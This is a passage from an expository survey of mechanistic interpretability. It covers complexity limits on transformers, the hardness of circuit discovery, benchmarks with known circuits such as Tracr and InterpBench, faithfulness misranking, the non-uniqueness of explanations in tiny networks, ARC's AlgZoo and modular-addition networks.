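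The definition leads to a method for comparing two networks without first working out what either one does. Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva, who wrote the paper, make variants of each network by altering components that appear to play no part in the behaviour. They then measure how well a linear function can map one network's activations to another's. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should resemble its own variants no more closely than it resembles the other network. The score, called congruity, is near 1 if the measure can't distinguish the two networks and near 0 if it always can.

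They first tried this on networks with known workings. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures and made a hundred networks for each. Four of the procedures sort the list, and the other two look for duplicates by other means. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting procedures but only 0.01 between those and the other two. So the score also reflected a broader similarity, as if "sorts the list first" were an interpretation at a coarser level.

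On indirect object identification, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found that the two families solve the task differently. If the result holds up, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the interpretation to one with 2.8 billion. However, the score relies on linear similarity between activations, so it could miss a shared procedure that two networks represent very differently.

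The definition must specify a level of detail. At one extreme, the interpretation is the network itself and we allow only one alignment map. It then has a single implementation, and any change to the weights that alters the activations makes a different interpretation. At the other extreme, the interpretation is a single step from input to output and we allow every map, so all networks with the same outputs implement it. Sun and Toneva argue that if we ask only whether two networks match at some level, without specifying which, any two networks that give the same outputs on the task would similarly count as running the same algorithm. An interpretation can therefore be unique, if at all, only relative to a chosen level of detail and class of maps.

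## Mathematical limits on what a network can compute and on finding out

We can reject some interpretations without looking inside the network, because no network of that design could run the proposed algorithm. The proofs come from complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory or hardware a problem requires. The theory also shows that searching for an explanation can take far more computation than running the network.

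### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

In complexity theory, a circuit is an arrangement of logic gates. This section calls it a "logic circuit" to distinguish it from the other sense of "circuit", a subset of a neural network's components. Fortnow (2025) explains in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* that a logic circuit is fixed hardware rather than a step-by-step program. Its size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal must pass through, one after another, to reach the output. A wide, shallow logic circuit performs many operations at once but few in sequence. Each logic circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n.

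The class TC⁰ contains the problems that a family of circuits can solve with a depth that doesn't grow with the input length n and a size that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each gate can read any number of inputs, and some gates check whether at least k of their inputs are 1. Removing those counting gates gives a weaker class, AC⁰, whose circuits can't determine whether most of n bits are 1.

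Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer falls within TC⁰, provided that the number of layers is fixed and the precision is logarithmic. With logarithmic precision, the network's state at each of the n tokens has at most c log n bits, for some constant c. The proof replaces each operation with a shallow circuit:

- A state of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a circuit of depth 3 can compute any function of it by looking up the answer in a table. With 1,024 tokens and 10 bits per state, an attention score that compares two states needs a table of about a million entries.
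- The weighted average in an attention head requires a sum of n numbers. Counting gates can compute this sum in a fixed depth, s.
- The network processes all tokens at the same time, so their circuits sit side by side and add no depth.

Each layer needs a circuit of depth 9 + 2s, and a transformer with d layers needs one of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This depth doesn't depend on the prompt length n, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but doesn't add sequential steps.

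Later work found that precision matters more than most other design choices. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that transformers of fixed depth stay within AC⁰ if the number of bits is fixed and within TC⁰ if it grows with the input, even when the layers also get wider. The bounds differ because a fixed number of bits can't hold an unlimited count. Real chips use a fixed number of bits, but 32 bits can count far beyond the length of an ordinary prompt, so TC⁰ is usually the more realistic bound.

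### What the bound rules out

A network of fixed depth can sort a list in one forward pass, but not by bubble sort. To sort 8, 3, 5, 1, it can count how many of the numbers are smaller than each one. The counts are 3, 1, 2 and 0, which give each number's place in the sorted list, and the network can compute them all at once. Bubble sort may need n − 1 passes through a list of n numbers, one after another, and a fixed number of layers can't carry these out in order once the list is long enough. We can therefore reject any explanation of a single forward pass as bubble sort on lists of any length, even though the network can sort.

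Ruling out whole tasks is harder because it usually depends on unproved assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that a log-precision transformer can't solve exactly on all large inputs. One is solving systems of linear equations, assuming TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time. Another is satisfiability, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. This result assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

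Most complexity theorists believe both assumptions, but nobody has proved either, even after a year in which AI systems settled many related questions. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proof concerns circuits that only add and multiply. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026) and earlier posts on the same blog explain that the result does not imply the corresponding separation for logic circuits. P versus NP was still open in December.

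Some limits need no such assumption. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (2026) credits Chen, Peng and Wu with the first unconditional limits on decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, when precision grows with the input. It extends their work with a task that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only if its layers are very wide. This result doesn't separate TC⁰ from P, because the logic circuits in TC⁰ can be wide enough to solve the task.

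### Worst cases and typical cases

Even if no shallow circuit solves a task on every input, one may still solve it on nearly all the inputs that occur. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy a shallow circuit can reach over a given distribution of inputs. The ceiling can be close to 100% even for a task that is impossible in the worst case, though for other tasks it is no better than guessing.

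They trained small transformers on tasks in which the input is a list of moves and the answer is their combined effect. Three of the tasks have 60 possible answers each. In the first, each move turns a clock hand with 60 positions, so the order of the moves doesn't matter and the network only has to add. In the second, each move rearranges four objects and turns a clock hand with five positions. In the third, each move rearranges five objects. Order matters in the second and third tasks, which both use only the rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce.

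| Task | Ceiling for shallow circuits | Four-layer transformers, one pass, 128 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 60-position clock | 100% | 100% |
| Four objects and a small clock | 100% | 25% |
| Five objects | 1.7% (chance) | 1.7% |

The limit for five objects depends on another unproved assumption, that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹. NC¹ is a class of circuits with two-input gates whose depth may grow with log n.

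The second task shows that the bound reveals little about the algorithm a network has learned. A shallow circuit could solve this task perfectly, but the trained networks did not learn one. They computed only the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order, which narrowed the 60 possibilities to four, and then guessed. We could not have predicted this from the theorem, which applies equally to every transformer of the same kind, trained or untrained.

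The theorem also rules out little for short inputs. On the five-object task, two-layer networks could follow about the first 8 moves, four-layer networks about 30, and eight-layer networks about 110. Someone who tested the eight-layer network only on short lists might conclude that it had a general method. The four-layer networks probably combine several moves in parallel, since a network that follows 30 moves in four layers is almost certainly not applying them one at a time.

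### How written steps lift the limit

The bound covers only a single forward pass. When a language model writes out intermediate steps (a chain of thought), each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Writing T tokens therefore takes T passes in sequence, and T can grow with the length of the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly exclude this case from their theorem.

On the five-object task, models that had learned to write the current arrangement after every move were always correct on sequences of up to 128 moves. When He, Fan and colleagues replaced the written steps with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. The extra tokens did not help because the model had not computed their content, so they widened the pass without adding sequential steps.

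Some of the other failures occurred because the models had not learned a method that the theorem permits. Models that wrote down the arrangement only after every k moves stayed at chance, although a single pass should be able to combine a few moves. Without written steps, Alibaba's Qwen3 language models scored at most 3% on the five-object task, even with only four moves. They did no better on the 60-position clock, where the ceiling is 100%.

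The same gap between possible and learned procedures exists for models that write out their steps. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) cites a proof that such a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, if someone sets its weights by hand. It also cites a 2026 theorem by Kraus and colleagues that limits what these models can learn. Under standard assumptions about how the model encodes positions, the tasks it can learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those in training are still within TC⁰.

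When a model reasons in writing, a complete account of one forward pass covers only one step of a longer procedure. The remaining steps depend on the text the model wrote and how later passes use it.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

A network might run a permitted algorithm in a small group of neurons that nobody can find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the cost of the search. Their results are for multi-layer perceptrons, networks made up of ordinary layers of neurons. Transformers contain such layers too, so the results also bear on the search for circuits of individual neurons in language models. Three of the problems they define are:

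- Sufficient circuit: given a network, an input and a number u, find at most u neurons that give the full network's output on their own.
- Circuit ablation: find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output.
- Circuit patching: given one source input and several base inputs, find at most u neurons such that patching in their activations from the source makes the network give the source's output on every base input.

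All three are NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check by running the network, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose answers are easy to check. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten neurons. Trying them all would take more than eight million years at a billion tests per second. An algorithm can skip many of these sets, but if P ≠ NP, no algorithm is efficient for every network.

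Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is probably even harder, because just checking a candidate is difficult. A network that takes 100 binary values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Researchers usually check a circuit on a dataset instead, so a circuit that passes may fail on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits that looked faithful in experiments later turned out not to be.

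Approximating the smallest sufficient circuit is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one arbitrarily close to the smallest size in percentage terms. They also rule out several kinds of algorithm that are usually, but not always, fast or correct. These results alone leave open a weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

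Counting the sufficient circuits in a network is also intractable. If we find one, we generally have no efficient way to learn how many others would pass the same test.

Adolfi and colleagues found that the difficulty remains even when the number of layers, the size of the circuit and several other quantities are small. A related problem is to find the fewest input values that fix the output whatever the other inputs are. This search is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

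The evidence that small depth doesn't help is weaker than it was in 2025. It depends on the assumption that no algorithm can find k people who all know one another in a group of n people in time f(k)·n^c, where f is any function and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. A major reason to believe this was the exponential time hypothesis, a conjectured lower bound on the time needed to solve a standard form of satisfiability. OpenAI refuted that conjecture in October 2026. Fortnow points out that its consequences may still be true, but they now need other support. The NP-completeness results don't depend on the conjecture.

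### Searches that stay feasible

Some less demanding searches have efficient algorithms. One looks for a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change that output. We can find one by deleting neurons from the full network one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one deleted. This takes at most one run per neuron, but the resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of neurons that contribute nothing.

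We can also efficiently find neurons whose activation is above a threshold on every input in one set, such as French sentences, and below it on every input in another. Adolfi and colleagues call these gnostic neurons. We can also feasibly check whether a given output stays the same no matter which combination of neurons we remove from a small set. A set of 20 neurons has about a million combinations to try.

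This may explain the mixed record of practical methods. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced a method that goes through a network and removes each component whose loss has little effect on the behaviour being studied. Because the method is efficient, we shouldn't expect it to find the smallest circuit in every network. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. These can help predict or change a behaviour on the inputs studied, but they may contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

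### What hardness means for trained networks

A hardness proof of this kind translates a known hard problem into a specially built network, so a search method that was fast on every network would also solve the hard problem quickly. Networks trained by gradient descent aren't designed to encode such problems, and they may have a structure that makes the search easier. Satisfiability, for example, is NP-complete, yet modern software solves many large practical instances. Researchers could try the same software on the local versions of the three circuit problems, which translate efficiently into satisfiability.

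Adolfi and colleagues doubt that circuits are easy to find in trained networks, because existing search methods often give conflicting results or return unfaithful circuits. These failures are suggestive, but a method can also fail on an easy problem if it uses a poor measure of success. Nobody has shown that the search is hard for a typical trained network.

If a search returns a circuit of 40 neurons, we can't rule out that a circuit of ten would also work, unless the method proves that none would for that particular network.

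Goldwasser and colleagues established a different kind of limit: under cryptographic assumptions, inspecting a network's weights cannot always reveal everything the network does.

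## Tests on systems whose workings are known or can be listed in full

Researchers usually cannot check their explanation of a trained network against a known correct one. To find out how far to trust an interpretability method, they can apply it to a system that people designed and therefore understand, or to a network so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

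The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. The Visual6502 project photographed the chip, traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied this simulator as if it were a brain, recording from it while it started up three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and analysing the recordings with standard neuroscience methods.

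In this case we know what a good analysis should find. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, and goes on to the next. To add two numbers, for example, it takes them from small stores called registers and sends them through an adder, which is made of logic gates built from transistors.

| Method | Result | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type |
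| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors are necessary for only one game | Transistors carry out parts of simple operations, not games |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seem strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct connection with pixel brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that differ between regions, much as in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
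| Test whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | The registers influence the accumulator (the register that holds results), but in Pitfall the accumulator doesn't influence the registers | Each influences the other |
| Reduce all the activity to six signals | Some signals follow the clock and the switch between reading and writing | Both are real parts of the chip, but they reveal little about how it processes information |

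The removal experiment was the closest to ablation in interpretability research. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games, so an investigator might conclude that some transistor is specialized for Donkey Kong. But all three games run on the same transistors and differ in the instructions stored in memory. The experiment correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but no transistor could have contained Donkey Kong's algorithm, because the algorithm was in the program.

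One objection is that the methods were poorly suited to a processor. Jonas and Kording note that neurons are analogue, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor, and that brains evolved whereas a small team of engineers designed the processor. They advise caution about generalising from processors to brains. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* adds that nobody knows whether a brain has a hierarchy of modules like a processor's. If it doesn't, a method could fail to find the processor's hierarchy and still be useful for brains.

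Jonas and Kording answer that brains also have modules, oscillations and a few connections that matter much more than the rest, so they see little reason to expect the methods to do better there. They concede that the choice of behaviour matters. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, but neuroscientists can seldom isolate one computation in a brain. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* discusses the experiment as part of a broader argument about whether we can infer the processes behind behaviour by examining the parts that carry them out.

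For artificial networks, I would draw a narrower lesson, that a component can be necessary for one of the tested behaviours without being specific to it. We can't tell from the study whether interchange interventions would have done better, because Jonas and Kording didn't use them to compare the chip with a proposed algorithm. They recommended testing methods on artificial systems first, and interpretability researchers have since built networks for this purpose.

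### Networks with a built-in algorithm

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a program written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

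One of the programs compiled with Tracr computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. It marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to that position. For the input x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr assigns the marking to a layer of neurons and the averaging to an attention head. Each token has a vector of 14 numbers, of which 12 encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. We can therefore look up where each variable is and check whether an interpretability method finds it.

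Trained networks are rarely as tidy as compiled models. In a compiled model, most of the weights and activations are zero, and every variable has its own dimensions throughout the network. Its attention heads either select a position or ignore it, whereas heads in language models often raise or lower probabilities by degrees. A method might succeed on a compiled model only because of this tidiness, so Lindner and colleagues treat such tests as a minimum requirement. They also mention that a good method might fail on compiled models because it relies on something that only real models have.

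"Tracr: Compiled Transformers as a Laboratory for Interpretability" also describes an attempt to make the compiled models more realistic by using gradient descent to compress their vectors into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. The model that counts x's needed only 6 dimensions instead of 14. A second model sorts a list by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one. After compression it still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's, even though the training penalised departures from the original's intermediate values. The average cosine similarity between the outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original had a separate dimension for every possible place in the list, while the compressed model seemed to store the place as a single number. The compressed model may still follow the same steps, but it represents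 the data differently, so the program is no longer an exact description of the model's internals.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train networks from scratch to implement a chosen circuit. They pair each component of an algorithm with a component of the network. During training they make the same interchange interventions on both and adjust the weights when the outputs differ. An earlier version of this technique never intervened on components outside the intended circuit, so these could do part of the computation unnoticed. Gupta and colleagues therefore penalize any change in the output when they swap the activations of one of these components.

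They trained each of the main models until it passed both kinds of test on all validation examples. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

The intended circuit is a less certain ground truth here than in a compiled model. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only components in the circuit affected the output. When they set activations to zero, components outside the circuit also affected it. They acknowledge that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network in a state it never otherwise enters. The training also doesn't guarantee that the network uses the intended circuit on unfamiliar kinds of input.

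Researchers score a discovery method by comparing the connections it selects with those in the intended circuit. The method keeps more connections at lenient settings than at strict ones. For each setting, they calculate the share of true connections the method keeps and the share of other connections it keeps by mistake. The score is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. A score of 1 means the method ranks every true connection above every false one, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

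Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the networks. The best were ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' pruning method, and a version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that uses integrated gradients, with no statistically significant difference between the two. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from gradients instead of testing it directly, and the integrated-gradients version averages this estimate over several points. ACDC clearly beat ordinary EAP and subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied mainly on circuits found by hand, had shown little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing.

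But the networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them to perfect scores. This could explain why some gradient-based methods did badly, in which case part of the ranking reflects how the benchmark was made. It also weakens their argument that a method which fails on these small networks will fail on large language models. The networks do resemble ordinarily trained ones more than Tracr's do, both in their weights and in how pruning affects them, but each contains only one small algorithm, while a language model has to do many things at once.

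### When the score favours the worse circuit

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness. They replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and check how closely the output still matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a circuit can score higher on faithfulness than another that reproduces the model's behaviour better.

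They used four tasks in pretrained language models, for which people had already published circuits, and ten from InterpBench. In their first experiment they made rival circuits by exchanging parts of a known circuit for parts outside it. They exchanged anything from a single connection to 75% of the circuit, always keeping its size the same. For each circuit they took two measurements:

- On 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness by comparing the circuit's output probabilities with the full model's.
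- On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, including the model's mistakes. For one task, which required a year later than a given one, they counted valid answers instead.

They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the second measurement. To score faithfulness, they replaced the outside signals with activations from other prompts (resampling), with averages, or with zeros. The second measurement always used resampling.

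With resampling throughout, the score misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the language-model tasks, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. No search method had produced these circuits, so the errors came from the score. The next comparison used circuits that four automated methods had found. The table shows the share of pairs misranked on the four language-model tasks. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to connections, and EAP-IG is EAP with integrated gradients.

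| Discovery method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Random guessing would misrank at most half of the pairs, so zeroing, in particular, was little better than chance. Two other common faithfulness scores gave similar results with resampling.

The size of the mistakes also matters. When a pair of edited circuits was misranked on the language-model tasks, picking the wrong one led to a median loss of 1 percentage point with resampling, but 14 points with zeros. On one InterpBench task, scoring with zeros often ranked edited circuits above the intended one, although they agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average. I think these results support using resampled faithfulness to reject bad circuits, but not to choose between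 good ones.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components in a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals changes what the components compute. A circuit can then score well because it works well with the replacement signals. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals, trying up to 50 random selections for each pair. In 96 cases they found a selection that reversed the ranking both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Restoring the outside signals entering one component was often enough. With 50 attempts per pair, some reversals would be expected by chance, and the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute, but the result is still good evidence that the replacements contribute to the misrankings.

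Geng and colleagues stress that agreement with the model's answers doesn't establish that a circuit is the actual mechanism, and their InterpBench results illustrate this. On all ten tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model on average at least as often as the built-in circuit did. On one task, 30 different circuits averaged 100% agreement, against 97.78% for the built-in one. Some of these may differ only in connections that have no effect, because the comparison required padding the built-in circuits. But we clearly could not have used a behavioural test to identify the circuit that Gupta and colleagues built in.

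### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search exhaustively so they could find out how many explanations can pass the usual tests. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

The researchers tried every subset of the network's neurons and connections and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then tried to describe every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by drawing a boundary between activations that count as 0 and those that count as 1. On average, 535.8 combinations of gates fitted each circuit, about 45,500 in all.

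They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and, after removing redundant mappings, found 159 with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

A second network of the same shape shows what these rival explanations look like. One of its circuits has four hidden neurons, here called P and Q in the first layer and R and S in the second. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of it, including these two:

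| Neuron | One explanation | A rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 unless both inputs are 1 (boundary at −0.003) | 1 only if both inputs are 0 (boundary at 0.321) |
| Q | 1 only if both inputs are 0 (boundary at 0.693) | 1 unless both inputs are 1 (boundary at 0.230) |
| R | 1 if the inputs are equal (boundary at 0.151) | 1 only if both inputs are 1 (boundary at 0.397) |
| S | 1 unless both inputs are 1 (boundary at 0.777) | 1 if the inputs differ (boundary at 0.987) |
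| Output | The opposite of R | A copy of S |

P and Q swap roles between the left-hand and right-hand explanations. The answer comes from R on the left and from S on the right. Yet both explanations fit the network's activations on every input.

Both explanations can fit because P's activation is low when both inputs are 1, high when both are 0, and in between when they differ. We can put the boundary on either side of the middle level, and the same is true of the other hidden neurons. Letting P and Q stand for the number of 1s in the input would remove this conflict, but allowing more kinds of description would also allow new candidate explanations. In one explanation the output doesn't depend on S, and in the other it doesn't depend on R, so changing each of them and observing the output might also help.

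Some of the other interpretations hardly differ. In several pairs, the only difference is what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. The algorithms that passed the intervention test in this second network are also similar. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four passed. One amounts to "at least one, and not both" and another to "not (both or neither)", which many people would call the same algorithm in different words. The other two add a redundant check. I would therefore not read the totals as counts of deeply different algorithms. But some interpretations do assign different roles to the same neurons, and claims about mechanisms are often meant to establish those roles.

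The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't reduce the candidates to one either.

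However, networks trained on more tasks had fewer explanations. With three neurons per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of logic gates learned at once rose from one to four, with no significant further change at five or six. Language models are vastly larger than these networks but also perform vastly more tasks, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger.

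Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network, with 784 inputs and two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its final part. That part is only three neurons wide, so it is more like the XOR networks than a language model. They accept that the problem may not carry over to large transformers, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why. They also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

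### Attempts at complete understanding

A more ambitious aim is to account for everything that makes a network perform well. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to turn small trained networks into Python programs. The networks were recurrent, meaning they read their input one item at a time and update a set of hidden neurons at each step. The method translates the hidden activations into whole numbers, treats the network as a machine that moves between a limited number of states, and searches for a short formula for each move. It solved 32 of 62 tasks. The programs are easy to read and check, but the method works only on networks whose states can be translated into whole numbers.

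In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a stricter test of an explanation, which is whether it helps us prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. They worked with small transformers that had learned to find the largest number in a list. We can always prove such a network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but this takes too long for larger networks and explains nothing. If we understand the mechanism, we can cover many inputs in one step and write a shorter, or "compact", proof. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to involve more understanding, and that proofs based on more faithful explanations guaranteed a higher accuracy. The main difficulty was noise, where the weights only roughly fit the explanation. We then have to allow for the largest error each mismatch could cause, and these allowances add up over the whole proof.

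*AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. For ARC, explaining a network means giving a mechanistic estimate of its performance, which is worked out from the weights and doesn't have to assume the worst case. Counting the network's mistakes on random examples doesn't qualify, because that shows how accurate it is but not why.

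ARC judges an estimate in two ways. The first is to check whether it comes closer to the true accuracy than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The second is surprise accounting, which measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves us to accept. Checking something about the weights that had one chance in two of being true adds one bit of surprise. A check with one chance in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. We then add any remaining surprise about the accuracy itself. We fully understand the network if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights, which roughly measures how much training had to get right.

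The networks that ARC has studied most closely find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis suggested a perfect version, which is easy to follow by hand. It has two neurons, p and q, which start at 0. When it reads a number x, it updates both at once:

new p = ReLU(q − p + x)

new q = ReLU(p − q − x)

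At the end, the score for the first position is p − q and the score for the second is q − p. If the numbers are 5 and 3, then p and q are 5 and 0 after the first step, and 0 and 2 after the second. The scores are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

The trained version has 10 parameters and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. Its decision depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs. The positive numbers a₀ and a₁ vary between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they match to within about 1 part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated an error rate very close to the measured one. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to do as well.

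The surprise comes to about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, so it counts the network as fully understood, but it didn't measure the optimisation separately.

Under surprise accounting, this kind of region-by-region check would not count as understanding a deep network, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth and the surprise would soon exceed all the information in the weights. By this measure, a complete record of a network's calculations can fail to explain it.

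The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks. Its estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smaller one.

ARC has not managed this for a network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC did work out roughly what 5 of the 16 hidden neurons do. One holds the largest earlier input, or 0 if all earlier inputs are negative, and another holds the amount by which the latest input exceeds that value. The other three compare the latest input with the largest number so far, in two cases leaving out one earlier input. These comparisons are useful because leaving out an input lowers the maximum only if that input was the largest, and the new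 maximum is then the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network that is right 99% of the time.

But ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the hand-built network, which has 22 hidden neurons. The descriptions of the trained network's first five neurons are only approximate, and most of the other 11 have dense connections. ARC could not use this partial account to estimate the network's accuracy well, and says that an estimate as efficient as sampling would be a major breakthrough.

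ARC's measure covers accuracy on random lists of numbers, so an explanation could pass with a perfect estimate and still omit a computation that doesn't affect that accuracy.

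## Networks trained on modular addition: what finding one algorithm rules out

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock the modulus is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Researchers have trained thousands of small networks on this task, usually with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113. The networks learn the task without being given an algorithm, and they are small enough to run on every possible input. This makes them useful for studying what we can infer about the rest of a network, and about other networks, after finding one algorithm.

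### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds two of them by adding their angles.

The vector for a number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency. Going from one number to the next turns the point by k/113 of a full circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs using standard trigonometric identities:

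cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees (cosine 0.5, sine −0.87) and 3 is at 90 degrees (cosine 0, sine 1). The identities give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 score 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

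With 113 numbers on the circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one at a given frequency. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores high at all five.

### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They found the first sign of the algorithm in the weights. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the embedding (the table of vectors for the input numbers), and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of these.

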